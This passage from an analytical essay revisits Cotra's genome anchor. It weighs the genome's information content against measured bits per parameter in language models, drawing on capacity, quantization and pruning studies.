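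The brain's share of the 6e8 bits remains a guess. If it is half, B falls to 3e8 and P to 3.75e7, which is 1.3 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. If it is a tenth, B is 6e7 and P is 7.5e6, which is 2 orders of magnitude below. Both values of P are within the three orders of magnitude she allowed below her central estimate.

### How much information selection can supply

Biologists have also asked how fast selection could have added information to the genome. Selection acts only through differences between individuals in fitness, or expected number of offspring, so its influence in each generation depends on how large those differences are.

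In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 1e8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began, or one bit every five years. At Cotra's rate, this is 1.25e7 parameters, a shift of −1.8 OOM. The estimate leaves out any information those ancestors already had. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden reached a similarly strict limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism's traits.

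The physicist David MacKay disagreed in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a population that varies only through mutation gains at most about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction raises this limit to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, because it brings together good genes from different parents. For a genome with 6e8 useful bits, the square root is about 24,000. Worden objected that MacKay treats fitness as a sum of contributions from separate genes, which Worden considers too unrealistic for any actual organism.

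Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit that doesn't need this assumption:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

Here N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In their example, N is 10,000, k is 2 and C is a modest 0.03, so the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could supply 6e8 bits, one tenth of the genome. At one bit per generation, the same amount would take 600 million generations.

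The limit is this high only when selection on each position is weak. To establish a mutation in a single generation, selection would have to stop everyone without it from breeding, which takes an enormous amount of fitness variation. Tilting the odds slightly over many generations uses far less of it per bit. Kimura's and Worden's limits are much stricter because their models leave out chance. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that human ancestors gained 6e8 bits in a million generations, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. But our ancestors had far more than a million generations, so the speed of selection doesn't rule out a count of 6e8.

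Selection also has to protect the information it has gained from new mutations. An older argument holds that it can protect only about 1/μ positions, where μ is the chance that a given position mutates in one generation. In humans μ is around 1.2e-8, which allows about 8e7 positions, or 1.7e8 bits at two bits each. Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated a similar limit of 25 megabytes (2e8 bits). *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* acknowledges that a computer simulation contradicted his calculation, but adds that the true amount may still be no larger than his figure.

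Weak selection also avoids this limit, provided that parents' genes mix. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 positions, each with one slightly better variant. Selection was so weak that each position held only 0.088 bits, but together the positions held 88 bits while requiring very little variation in fitness. By their formula, a real population could typically maintain much more information this way than its genome can hold, so the length of the genome or some other factor would set the limit instead.

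This is the best reason to think that one tenth of the genome is too low. The usual tests for constraint would miss positions under such weak selection, but there are a lot of them. If the other nine tenths of the genome held an average of 0.1 bits per base pair, they would add almost 3e8 bits to the 6e8. Nobody has measured that average, and it could just as well be close to zero.

### The cell that reads the genome

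DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so B should arguably be larger than the genome. This is the earlier objection about dinosaur DNA in an ostrich, and the reply to it does not establish how much information is common to every womb.

Recent biology strengthens the objection. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains that a gene's effect depends on which proteins are present, how the DNA is folded, and which chemical marks are attached to it. Cells copy some of these marks when they divide, so they pass on information that isn't in the sequence. The biologist Adrian Woolfson argues that these factors matter as much as the genome itself.

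Influences outside the DNA sequence may matter as much as the sequence without containing as many bits. The human genome has about 28 million places where a cell commonly attaches a chemical mark called a methyl group. If each place holds one bit, they add 2.8e7 bits, about 5% of the 6e8, and an early embryo erases most of these marks. The same genome encodes most of the proteins that fold and read the DNA, although a fertilised egg needs a working set of them to begin with. Diet and culture, which Quanta also lists, correspond to a model's training data, so they don't belong in the parameter count.

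A neural network's parameters also do nothing without a chip and a program to run them, yet the parameter count doesn't include the chip's design. Leaving the cell out of B therefore treats the genome and the network alike. But the cell may do more for the genome than a chip does for a network. Proteins fold into shape through the laws of chemistry, and growing tissues organise themselves partly through physical forces, which genes don't have to describe. If a network has to learn the equivalent of these processes, it will need more parameters for the same genomic information. That would be a reason to lower b, the number of bits each parameter stands for, and leave B unchanged.

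## How many bits a trained parameter has been measured to hold

The conversion also needs b, the number of bits that one parameter stands for. A parameter's storage size, usually 16 or 32 bits, sets only an upper limit. Its capacity is the most information that training can put into it, averaged over the network. Capacity is lower than storage size because many different parameter settings make the network behave the same way. Changing the last digits of a parameter rarely affects the output, and swapping two neurons along with their connections reorders the parameters without changing the network's behaviour. Training also reaches only some of the possible settings.

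### Measuring capacity

Researchers measure capacity by training a network on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculating how much of it the network has retained. They use random data, which a network can predict only by having stored it. Ordinary text is unsuitable because a network can also predict a sentence by having learned English.

The calculation uses the probability that the network gives to the data. Recording an outcome of probability p takes −log2(p) bits, so for a random sequence x,

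bits retained = (bits in x) − (−log2 p(x)).

Suppose a sequence has 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, so the sequence holds 704. If the trained network gives the sequence a probability of 2^−104, recording it with the network's help takes 104 bits, and the other 600 must be in the parameters. Researchers add up these stored bits over all the sequences and repeat the experiment with larger datasets until the total stops rising. Dividing that total by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter. The result is a lower bound, since a better training method might have stored more.

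### Two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge language models can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. These attributes carry 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. They wrote the facts into short biographies with varied wording, but counted only the bits in the facts, so a network got no credit for predicting stock phrases.

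In tests of language models similar to GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, the best models of every size held at least 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none held more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. The depth and width of the network made little difference, and newer designs such as LLaMA and Mistral also reached about 2 bits with enough training. The models could use the facts and not only recite them, since after some further training on questions about half of the people in the training data, they could answer questions about the other half.

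Allen-Zhu and Li then quantized the models, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits than it had in training. Parameters reduced from 16 bits to 8 still held 2 bits of knowledge each, but those reduced to 4 bits held only 0.7. They quantized the models only after training and with a single software package, so the drop to 0.7 may be due more to the package than to a limit of 4-bit parameters.

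They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model held only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter, counting all parameters in both. So the relevant number for the conversion is the total parameter count, including parameters that are inactive for a given token.

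### 3.6 bits per parameter for random tokens

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on the random sequences described above, for a million steps each. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits, with no strong dependence on size.

When they repeated the experiment with 32 bits of storage per parameter instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, or 9%. Nearly all of the extra storage went unused, which is a good reason not to use storage size as b.

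Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from the length of training. A dataset just large enough to fill Morris and colleagues' 6.9-million-parameter model has about 36,000 sequences. At 2,048 sequences per step, the model trained on each one about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies. Tan, Du and Feng tracked the effect directly in a 2.2-million-parameter model (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). Its capacity was 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly.

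The data also differ. A model trained on biographies has to learn sentence patterns as well as facts, and the patterns take up parameters without adding to the number of bits measured. It also has to store each fact so that it can recognise it in different wordings, whereas a random sequence always appears in the same form. Neither experiment shows how much each of these differences contributes. For the genome anchor, 2 bits seems the more relevant figure, because a useful model has to apply what it stores in new situations.

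### Capacity in other kinds of network

Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers add to a finished network and train while its original parameters stay fixed. These held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their size and position. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters held 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the layers that process each token separately, and 2.03 when attached to the layers that combine information between tokens. Another method trains only extra inputs placed before the text, and these held 0.19 bits per parameter.

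The fixed network did not need to be trained for an adapter to store information. After Tan and colleagues added a single adjustable number to scale the output, an adapter on a network with random parameters held 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than an adapter on a trained network.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Their two-layer networks had to memorize one random label for each four-token input, so each example contained far less information to store than a 64-token sequence.

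The figures range from 0.19 to 3.95, a factor of 20, even though every network involved was a small transformer, the standard design for language models. The literal reading of the anchor requires a new architecture, and these results suggest that b for that architecture is very uncertain.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) runs the conversion in the other direction, using the facts a model knows to estimate the parameter counts of commercial models whose developers keep their size secret. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Reasoning helps little with such questions, so a model that answers them correctly must have stored the answers.

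Li tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn, fitted the trend to the others, and used it to estimate the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the number active for each token, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

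Li credits an independent check by Sturb and LawrenceC, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, with finding that the first version's scoring did not match its description and that its estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The revised version drops the penalty and removes 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, but it still underestimates models that refuse to answer when they are unsure.

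The method fits a line to models of known size without counting the bits they store, so it doesn't yield a value for b. The capacity experiments used networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but Li's results from full-sized models suggest that the link between parameters and stored facts continues to at least a thousand times that size. The link is loose in practice, with a 90% prediction interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 (0.5 OOM) in each direction. That factor is about as large as the difference between most of the measured capacities.

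### What the measurements do to the parameter count

If every base pair counts for two bits, so that B = 6e9, the measured capacities convert as follows:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter (b) | Implied parameter count (P) | Shift (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, longest training | 3.95 | 1.5e9 | +0.3 |
| Random tokens, usual estimate | 3.6 | 1.7e9 | +0.35 |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3e9 | +0.6 |
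| Facts, 100 exposures | 1 | 6e9 | +0.9 |
| Random labels | 0.785 | 7.6e9 | +1.0 |
| Facts, quantized to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 8.6e9 | +1.1 |
| Random tokens, trained inputs only | 0.19 | 3.2e10 | +1.6 |

All of these shifts are upward. Cotra's rate of eight bits per parameter is about twice the highest rate measured in these experiments.

However, the table compares the genome's storage size (6e9 bits) with the amount of information a parameter holds (b). Using storage size for both, at 16 bits per parameter, gives 3.75e8 parameters, a shift of −0.3. Using information content for both, assuming a tenth of the genome is functional and a parameter holds 2 bits, gives 3e8 parameters, a shift of −0.4. The upward shift of 0.6 appears only when the genome is measured by storage size and the parameters by information content.

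### Whether a limit on facts applies to skills

Capacity limits information of any kind, so a limit measured on facts such as birth dates also applies if the genome encodes ways of learning and behaving. A network that needs K bits to specify what it does must have at least K / b parameters, where b is the measured capacity in bits per parameter. The actual count could be much higher if training uses parameters less efficiently for skills than for facts.

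Song and Ye's experiments include an example of such inefficiency. They trained networks to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems. Memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest networks that could also solve new problems had only slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. Yet the rule fits into about 20 characters of Python, or 160 bits. If a network needs 50,000 parameters to learn it, each parameter accounts for about 0.003 bits of the rule. At that rate, 6e9 bits would convert to 2e12 parameters, 3.4 orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure and outside the range she allowed.

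That number is too extreme to use as an estimate. A larger network could use the same arithmetic for many tasks, so each additional rule would require fewer parameters. The Python version also relies on an interpreter that already does arithmetic, though the genome similarly relies on a cell. But the example shows that the number of bits in a compact set of instructions can be a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs to learn to follow them.

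Other evidence suggests that a network can gain skill without gaining capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that run the same layers several times before answering, so they do more computation per parameter, as the genome anchor requires. On invented biographies, models with and without loops both held about 2 bits per parameter. But on nested arithmetic problems with ten operations, a two-layer network solved 21.5% when it ran once and 98.1% when it ran six times. An ordinary twelve-layer network, which does the same amount of computation as the looped one with about six times as many parameters, solved 93.6%.

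At a larger scale, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters roughly matched an ordinary model with 4 billion on most benchmarks, a difference of about 0.5 OOM. This makes the literal reading of the anchor somewhat more plausible, but that reading requires millions of operations per parameter, far more than the four or six passes these looped models make.

Better training methods also affect skills and facts differently. Li compared open models released between 2023 and 2026 and found no clear improvement in factual knowledge at a given size. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given size. So a skill requires fewer parameters now than it would with the 2020 methods that Cotra assumed.

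Heavy quantization gives weaker evidence of the same split. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested models that other people had compressed to about 2.6 bits per parameter. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions of rare words, but usually kept much more of their ability to put those words into sentences. One model suggested that "dirge" was a misspelling of "dire", and also wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". But copying a word from the prompt into a sentence is easy, so the experiment doesn't show that harder skills would survive.

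### Whether trained models fill their capacity

Dividing by capacity also assumes that a trained model uses all of its capacity. If it uses only half, it needs twice as many parameters to hold the same information, which raises the count by 0.3 OOM.

Large language models are trained on enough data to fill their parameters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 2.9e10 bits, while the uncompressed text takes up 5.6e13 bits, nearly 2,000 times as many. When they trained small models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, the models memorised less and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model with no capacity left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

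Song and Ye found that a network can learn a general rule before its capacity is full. Some of their networks had room to memorise all the answers but learned to solve new problems as quickly as those in the training set. This happened in the smaller networks, where memorising a random dataset of the same size took longer than learning the rule. In larger networks, memorising was faster, so it came first.

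Even a full model may hold a lot of useless information. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, 6e9 bits would need 1.2e11 parameters, a shift of +2.2. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A commenter on *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* expects developers to spend less effort on very obscure facts, which would leave more room for other things.

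Tan and colleagues measured how much a model memorises while being trained on a skill. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, which raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 95%. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, out of a capacity of more than 4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The 193 bits exclude anything it learned about addition in general, so they don't measure how much of the adapter's capacity the skill itself used.

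That training supplied the correct answers. When the adapter instead learned by trial and error, with a reward for each correct attempt, it reached the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits specific to the problems. Trial and error is closer to the training assumed in the genome anchor, where each example ends in success or failure. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and much less if nearly all attempts end the same way. Under Cotra's scaling law, a model of the anchor's size needs about 28 examples per parameter, so rewards could supply up to 28 bits per parameter, several times the measured capacity. But if each attempt supplied only a twentieth of a bit, the total would be 1.4 bits per parameter, and the rewards alone could not fill the model.

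## Whether quantization and pruning raise or lower the count

Developers compress trained networks to save memory and make them run faster. They can quantize a network, prune it by setting some of its parameters to zero, or do both. Language models often work nearly as well afterwards, which implies that much of an ordinary network's storage holds nothing useful. Whether this raises or lowers the genome anchor's parameter count depends on what one holds fixed.

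To quantize a network, a developer picks a short list of allowed values and rounds every weight to the nearest one. Four bits per weight allow 16 values. Each block of weights, often 64 or 128, also shares a scale factor that multiplies the rounded values, and storing it adds a fraction of a bit per weight. The simplest approach is to round the weights after training. Developers can also build the rounding into training, so that the network computes its outputs from rounded weights while the training program adjusts a precise copy in small steps. This lets the weights adapt to the rounding, which matters a lot at very low precision.

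To prune a network, a developer estimates how much each weight affects the output and sets the least important weights to zero. The developer often then trains the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost performance.

### Fixed information or fixed performance

If an engineer can remove nine tenths of a network's weights without reducing its performance, the natural conclusion is that the task needs only a tenth as many parameters. This conclusion comes from holding performance fixed and finding the smallest network that achieves it.

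The genome anchor starts from an amount of information, B, rather than a measured performance, and the parameter count is P = B / b, where b is the average information per parameter. If most of a trained network's weights are dispensable, the average weight holds less information than its storage size suggests. Redundancy in trained networks is therefore a reason to expect a lower b and more parameters for the same genome.

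The same rule applies to quantization. If a model works as well at 4 bits per weight as at 16, everything its behaviour depends on fits into those 4 bits, so b is at most 4. It could be lower, since a better method might need only 3. Dividing B = 6e9 by the number of bits per weight gives 1.5e9 parameters at 4 bits (+0.3 OOM), 3.8e9 at 1.58 bits (+0.7) and 6e9 at 1 bit (+0.9). These counts are right only if the compressed model is as good as the original.

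### How few bits per weight are enough

The evidence for 4 bits is strong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, took finished models with up to 8 billion parameters and continued training them with rounded weights. At 3 and 4 bits, the models came close to their original accuracy after 10 billion tokens of extra training. At 2 bits and below, accuracy levelled off after about 30 billion tokens without fully recovering. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3 had these average scores on five tests of common-sense reasoning, where guessing would score about 35:

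| Bits per weight | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 74.6 |
| 2 | 71.2 |
| 1.58 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 64.1 |

The extra training changed the weights by 10 to 20% at 3 and 4 bits, but by about 40% at lower precisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training only has to compensate for rounding errors at 3 or 4 bits, but has to find a new arrangement of weights at 2 bits or fewer.

A 1.58-bit weight is ternary. It can only be −1, 0 or 1 (times the scale), so it holds at most log2(3), or about 1.58, bits. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reported that a ternary model trained on 2 trillion tokens beat StableLM-3B, an ordinary model, on every test. Liu and colleagues objected that such claims relied on comparisons with 16-bit models that were weak by current standards.

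*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a later ternary model with stronger competitors. The model has 2 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.19 across 16 benchmarks, compared with 55.23 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary model from Alibaba. It did slightly better on school arithmetic problems (58 against 57) and clearly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53 against 60). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because the ternary model had more parameters and Qwen was trained on more data (18 trillion tokens).

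Even 1.58 bits slightly overstates what a ternary weight holds, because it assumes that all three values are equally common. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 ternary models and found that they made up 30% to 51.5% of the weights. The model with the most zeros fits into 1.485 bits per weight. At that rate, the genome converts to 4.0e9 parameters instead of 3.8e9, a difference of only 0.03 OOM.

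Real model files are larger than these figures suggest. *Ternix* (2026) describes a ternary model with 9 billion parameters whose weights take up 2.53 gigabytes, or about 2.2 bits each. Files like this also have to store the scales, and developers often keep a few parts of the network at higher precision.

Some methods use less than one bit per weight by making groups of weights share storage. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces weights to plus or minus signs and replaces patterns of signs with pointers to a shared list. For illustration, a 16-bit pointer to one of 65,536 patterns, each 20 signs long, would take 0.8 bits per weight. LLaMA-2-13B lost 3.1% of its accuracy when compressed to 0.8 bits per weight with this method. Taken at face value, this gives 7.5e9 parameters, a shift of +1.0. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes down to 0.5 bits with losses it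 describes as tolerable, which would give 1.2e10 parameters, a shift of +1.2.

But accuracy on multiple-choice tests can hide a lot of damage. A more sensitive measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. In *BitShare* (2026), compression doubled the perplexity of LLaMA-2 models at 1.6 to 2.0 bits per weight, depending on their size. A model with doubled perplexity needs one extra bit to record each token, so it has lost a good deal of what it learned. Newer methods may do better, but the results below one bit per weight don't show that a model can be compressed that far and remain intact.

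Perplexity can also fail to reflect a drop in capacity. *Linger and Lose* (2026) describes small ternary models that learned facts and then lost more than half of their measured capacity during training, while their average prediction error barely changed.

### Converting low-bit parameters into ordinary ones

Cotra's rule for how much data a model needs is based on ordinary parameters, so the anchor's count should be in ordinary parameters too. A model needs more one-bit parameters than ordinary ones to be equally good. Dividing the genome's information by one bit per parameter gives 6e9 one-bit parameters, which would be equivalent to fewer ordinary ones.

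Precision scaling laws provide the exchange rate. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the precision of its weights. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and found that low precision affects the error as if the model had fewer parameters. For a model with N parameters at w bits each, they give the effective number as

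N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−w/γ)),

where γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. Extra bits help a lot when w is small and hardly at all once w is several times γ.

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, fitted a separate multiplier for each precision instead of assuming a formula. They trained LLaMA-style models with rounding from the start and found that a one-bit parameter was worth 0.466 of a 16-bit parameter. It therefore takes 1 / 0.466 = 2.1 one-bit parameters, and 2.1 bits, to replace an ordinary one. The other precisions work the same way:

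| Bits per weight | Worth in 16-bit parameters | Bits needed to replace one 16-bit parameter | Implied parameter count (P) | Shift (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.923 | 4.3 | 1.4e9 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 2.8 | 2.1e9 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 2.1 | 2.8e9 | +0.6 |

The correction hardly matters at 4 bits, but at 1 bit it cuts the count from 6e9 to 2.8e9. Ternary weights should fall between the last two rows. Ma and colleagues' ternary model provides a rough check. Leaving aside the tables that convert tokens into numbers, it takes up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for the Qwen model that it nearly matches. The Qwen weights have 16 bits each, so the ternary model uses about 16 × 0.4 / 2.6 = 2.5 bits per Qwen weight.

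Another fit gives a somewhat higher figure. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) used the same formula as Kumar and colleagues and found γ = 3.32 for their best rounding method, which adapts the allowed values to the weights instead of spacing them evenly. Their one-bit format takes 1.25 bits per weight, including the scales. Under the formula, each such weight is worth 0.31 of an ordinary one, so replacing an ordinary parameter takes about 4 bits and the count is 1.5e9 (+0.3).

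Maskey and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the anchor's premise, because they held the amount of storage fixed. They gave three models about 7.8 gigabytes each, or ten times the size of the genome, and divided the space differently:

| Model | MMLU | School arithmetic | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters at 16 bits | 33.2 | 27.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 billion at 4 bits | 50.9 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
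| 31 billion at 1 bit | 51.6 | 45.3 | 30.0 |

Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on all 12 benchmarks, and the one-bit model scored highest on nine. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation needed to train a larger model on the same data. Still, the result suggests that a model with a fixed number of bits performs better when they are spread over many parameters.

Kumar and colleagues were more pessimistic about low precision. They calculated that 7 or 8 bits make the best use of training computation, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. But those figures are for training runs that also round the network's intermediate results, which does much more harm than rounding the weights alone. In Frantar and colleagues' experiments, rounding both to one bit reduced the multiplier from 0.466 to 0.067. *QuEST* (2025) has since lowered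 the best precision for rounding both to about 4 bits. Intermediate results aren't parameters, so the figures for rounding weights alone are the relevant ones here.

A weakness of all these multipliers is the assumption that more parameters can always make up for lower precision. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage is permanent. They give an example with a single weight whose best value is 1/4 but which has to be rounded to a whole number. When the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the precise copy up until it rounds to 1, and then training pushes it back down. The rounded weight ends up at 0 three quarters of the time and at 1 the rest. Its average squared error is

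3/4 × (1/4)² + 1/4 × (3/4)² = 3/16,

three times the error of simply staying at 0, and further training doesn't reduce it.

To allow for this, Kim and colleagues added terms to the scaling law that don't shrink with more parameters or more data, and the new law predicted larger runs more accurately than earlier ones. The effect was small in their tests, where the best 4-bit training method raised the error of a 430-million-parameter model by 1.07%. *pQuant* (2026) also found a gap between ordinary models and one-bit or ternary models that persisted up to 1.3 billion parameters. If scaling up doesn't remove the damage, replacing an ordinary parameter takes more low-precision parameters in a large model than in a small one. That would raise b and bring the count back down towards Cotra's figure.

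The counts in this section use the full 6e9 bits of the genome. Using only the functional tenth divides each count by ten. At 2.5 bits per parameter, for example, the count drops from 2.4e9 to 2.4e8.

### Training data and tolerance for rounding

How well a finished model survives rounding may depend on how much data it learned from. Kumar and colleagues rounded models after training and found that the added error was approximately

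C × (D^a / N^c) × e^(−w/g),

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters except N and w are fitted constants. The exponents a and c were similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Their explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so there is less unused detail for rounding to remove. At high enough ratios, extra training data even made the rounded model worse.

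This would affect the anchor because small models are now trained on far more data than the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-3-8B was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, and in *BitShare*'s tests its perplexity doubled at 2.30 bits. The older LLaMA-2-7B was trained on about 300 tokens per parameter, and its perplexity doubled at 2.02 bits. The 70-billion-parameter models fit the pattern less well. LLaMA-3-70B was trained on only about 200 tokens per parameter, yet its perplexity doubled at 2.91 bits, a higher bit count than for the 8B model.

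In the rare-word tests by Singh and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 67% of its correct definitions at 2.6 bits per weight, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost under 4%. The difference was in the expected direction, since both had learned from roughly the same amount of text and the smaller one therefore had several times as many tokens per parameter. Models above about 3 billion parameters generally kept most of their definitions at this precision, and 4-bit versions were reliable from 1 billion parameters up.

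Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation. They rounded weights saved at many points during the training of six families of open models. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding stayed about the same through some 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only near the end, when the developers made the usual final reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). In a controlled test with a small model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues finished training after different amounts of data, from 12 to 100 billion tokens, and the damage was similar each time.

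On this account, a finished model's sensitivity to rounding depends partly on how its training ended, which makes it a weaker measure of how much information the weights hold. Averaging the weights of several training runs made models more tolerant of rounding, though there is no obvious reason why averaging would remove information. Experiments that build rounding into training are therefore better evidence for b, because they let the weights adapt.

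If Kumar and colleagues are right, the genome anchor's model could tolerate compression relatively poorly. At 28 examples per parameter and five subjective years per example, it would get more than 4 billion subjective seconds per parameter. A model that learned from all of this experience, and not only from the success or failure at the end, would probably fill its parameters, which would put b close to the capacity limit and the count at the low end of the range.

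### The cost of recording which weights survive

A pruned network's parameter count can mean either the dense count, which includes every weight the network had before pruning, or the surviving count, which includes only the weights left afterwards. The dense count can be higher than Cotra's figure while the surviving count is lower, because storing a pruned network takes bits for the positions of the surviving weights as well as for their values.

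Suppose that 10 out of 100 weights survive. There are about 1.7e13 ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, so recording which ones they are takes log2(1.7e13) = 44 bits, or 0.44 per original weight. In a large network where a share s of the weights survives, the cost per original weight approaches

H(s) = −s × log2(s) − (1 − s) × log2(1 − s).

For s = 0.1, recording which weights survive takes 0.47 bits per original weight. If each survivor's value takes 4 bits, the values add 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 bits per original weight, for a total of 0.87. Dividing the genome's 6e9 bits by 0.87 gives a dense count of 6.9e9, about one order of magnitude more than Cotra's 7.5e8. The surviving count is 6.9e8, almost the same as Cotra's, because each survivor accounts for 8.7 bits.

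If half of the weights survive, the positions cost a full bit per original weight and the values cost 2. The dense count is then 6e9 / 3 = 2e9, and the surviving count is 6e9 / 6 = 1e9. The table adds two other cases, all with 4-bit values:

| Share surviving | Bits per original weight | Dense count (shift) | Bits per survivor | Surviving count (shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0e9 (+0.4) | 6.0 | 1.0e9 (+0.1) |
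| 25% | 1.8 | 3.3e9 (+0.6) | 7.2 | 8.3e8 (0.0) |
| 10% | 0.87 | 6.9e9 (+1.0) | 8.7 | 6.9e8 (0.0) |
| 1% | 0.12 | 5.0e10 (+1.8) | 12.1 | 5.0e8 (−0.2) |

The dense count rises quickly as pruning gets more severe, while the surviving count only halves between the first row and the last. When few weights survive, the position of each holds more information, which offsets much of the information lost by having fewer of them. With 4-bit values, the surviving count drops below Cotra's figure once fewer than about 16% of the weights survive. Which count matters for the anchor depends on whether training needs data for weights that the developer later discards.

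Software doesn't always record the positions of nonzero weights in the theoretical minimum number of bits. Georganas and colleagues use a bitmap, which has one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero, and store one more bit for the sign of each nonzero weight. A ternary model with a share z of zeros therefore takes 2 − z bits per weight. A bitmap is close to ideal when about half of the weights are zero, but when only 10% are nonzero, it uses more than twice the necessary 0.47 bits per weight. Liu and colleagues had argued that the overhead of recording positions makes this approach worthwhile for ternary models only above 90% zeros. But the bitmap method beat the usual way of packing ternary weights once zeros exceeded 37.5%, as they did in 26 of the 29 models.

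Developers can also store the positions of removed weights in fewer bits by restricting which weights they remove. *Sherry* (2026) sets exactly one weight to zero in every group of four and makes the other three plus or minus one. The zero has 4 possible positions and the signs have 8 combinations, so each group has 32 possibilities and fits into 5 bits. That is 1.25 bits per weight, including 0.5 for the zero's position.

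Removing whole neurons or layers leaves a smaller dense network, so the positions of the remaining weights take almost no space to store. With 4-bit values, the parameter count is 1.5e9, the same as for quantization alone. But networks tolerate less of this kind of pruning. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20% of Qwen3-32B lowered its average score from 72.1 to 71.1, and removing 20% of Qwen3-4B lowered its average score from 65.4 to 63.0.

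### How many weights language models can lose

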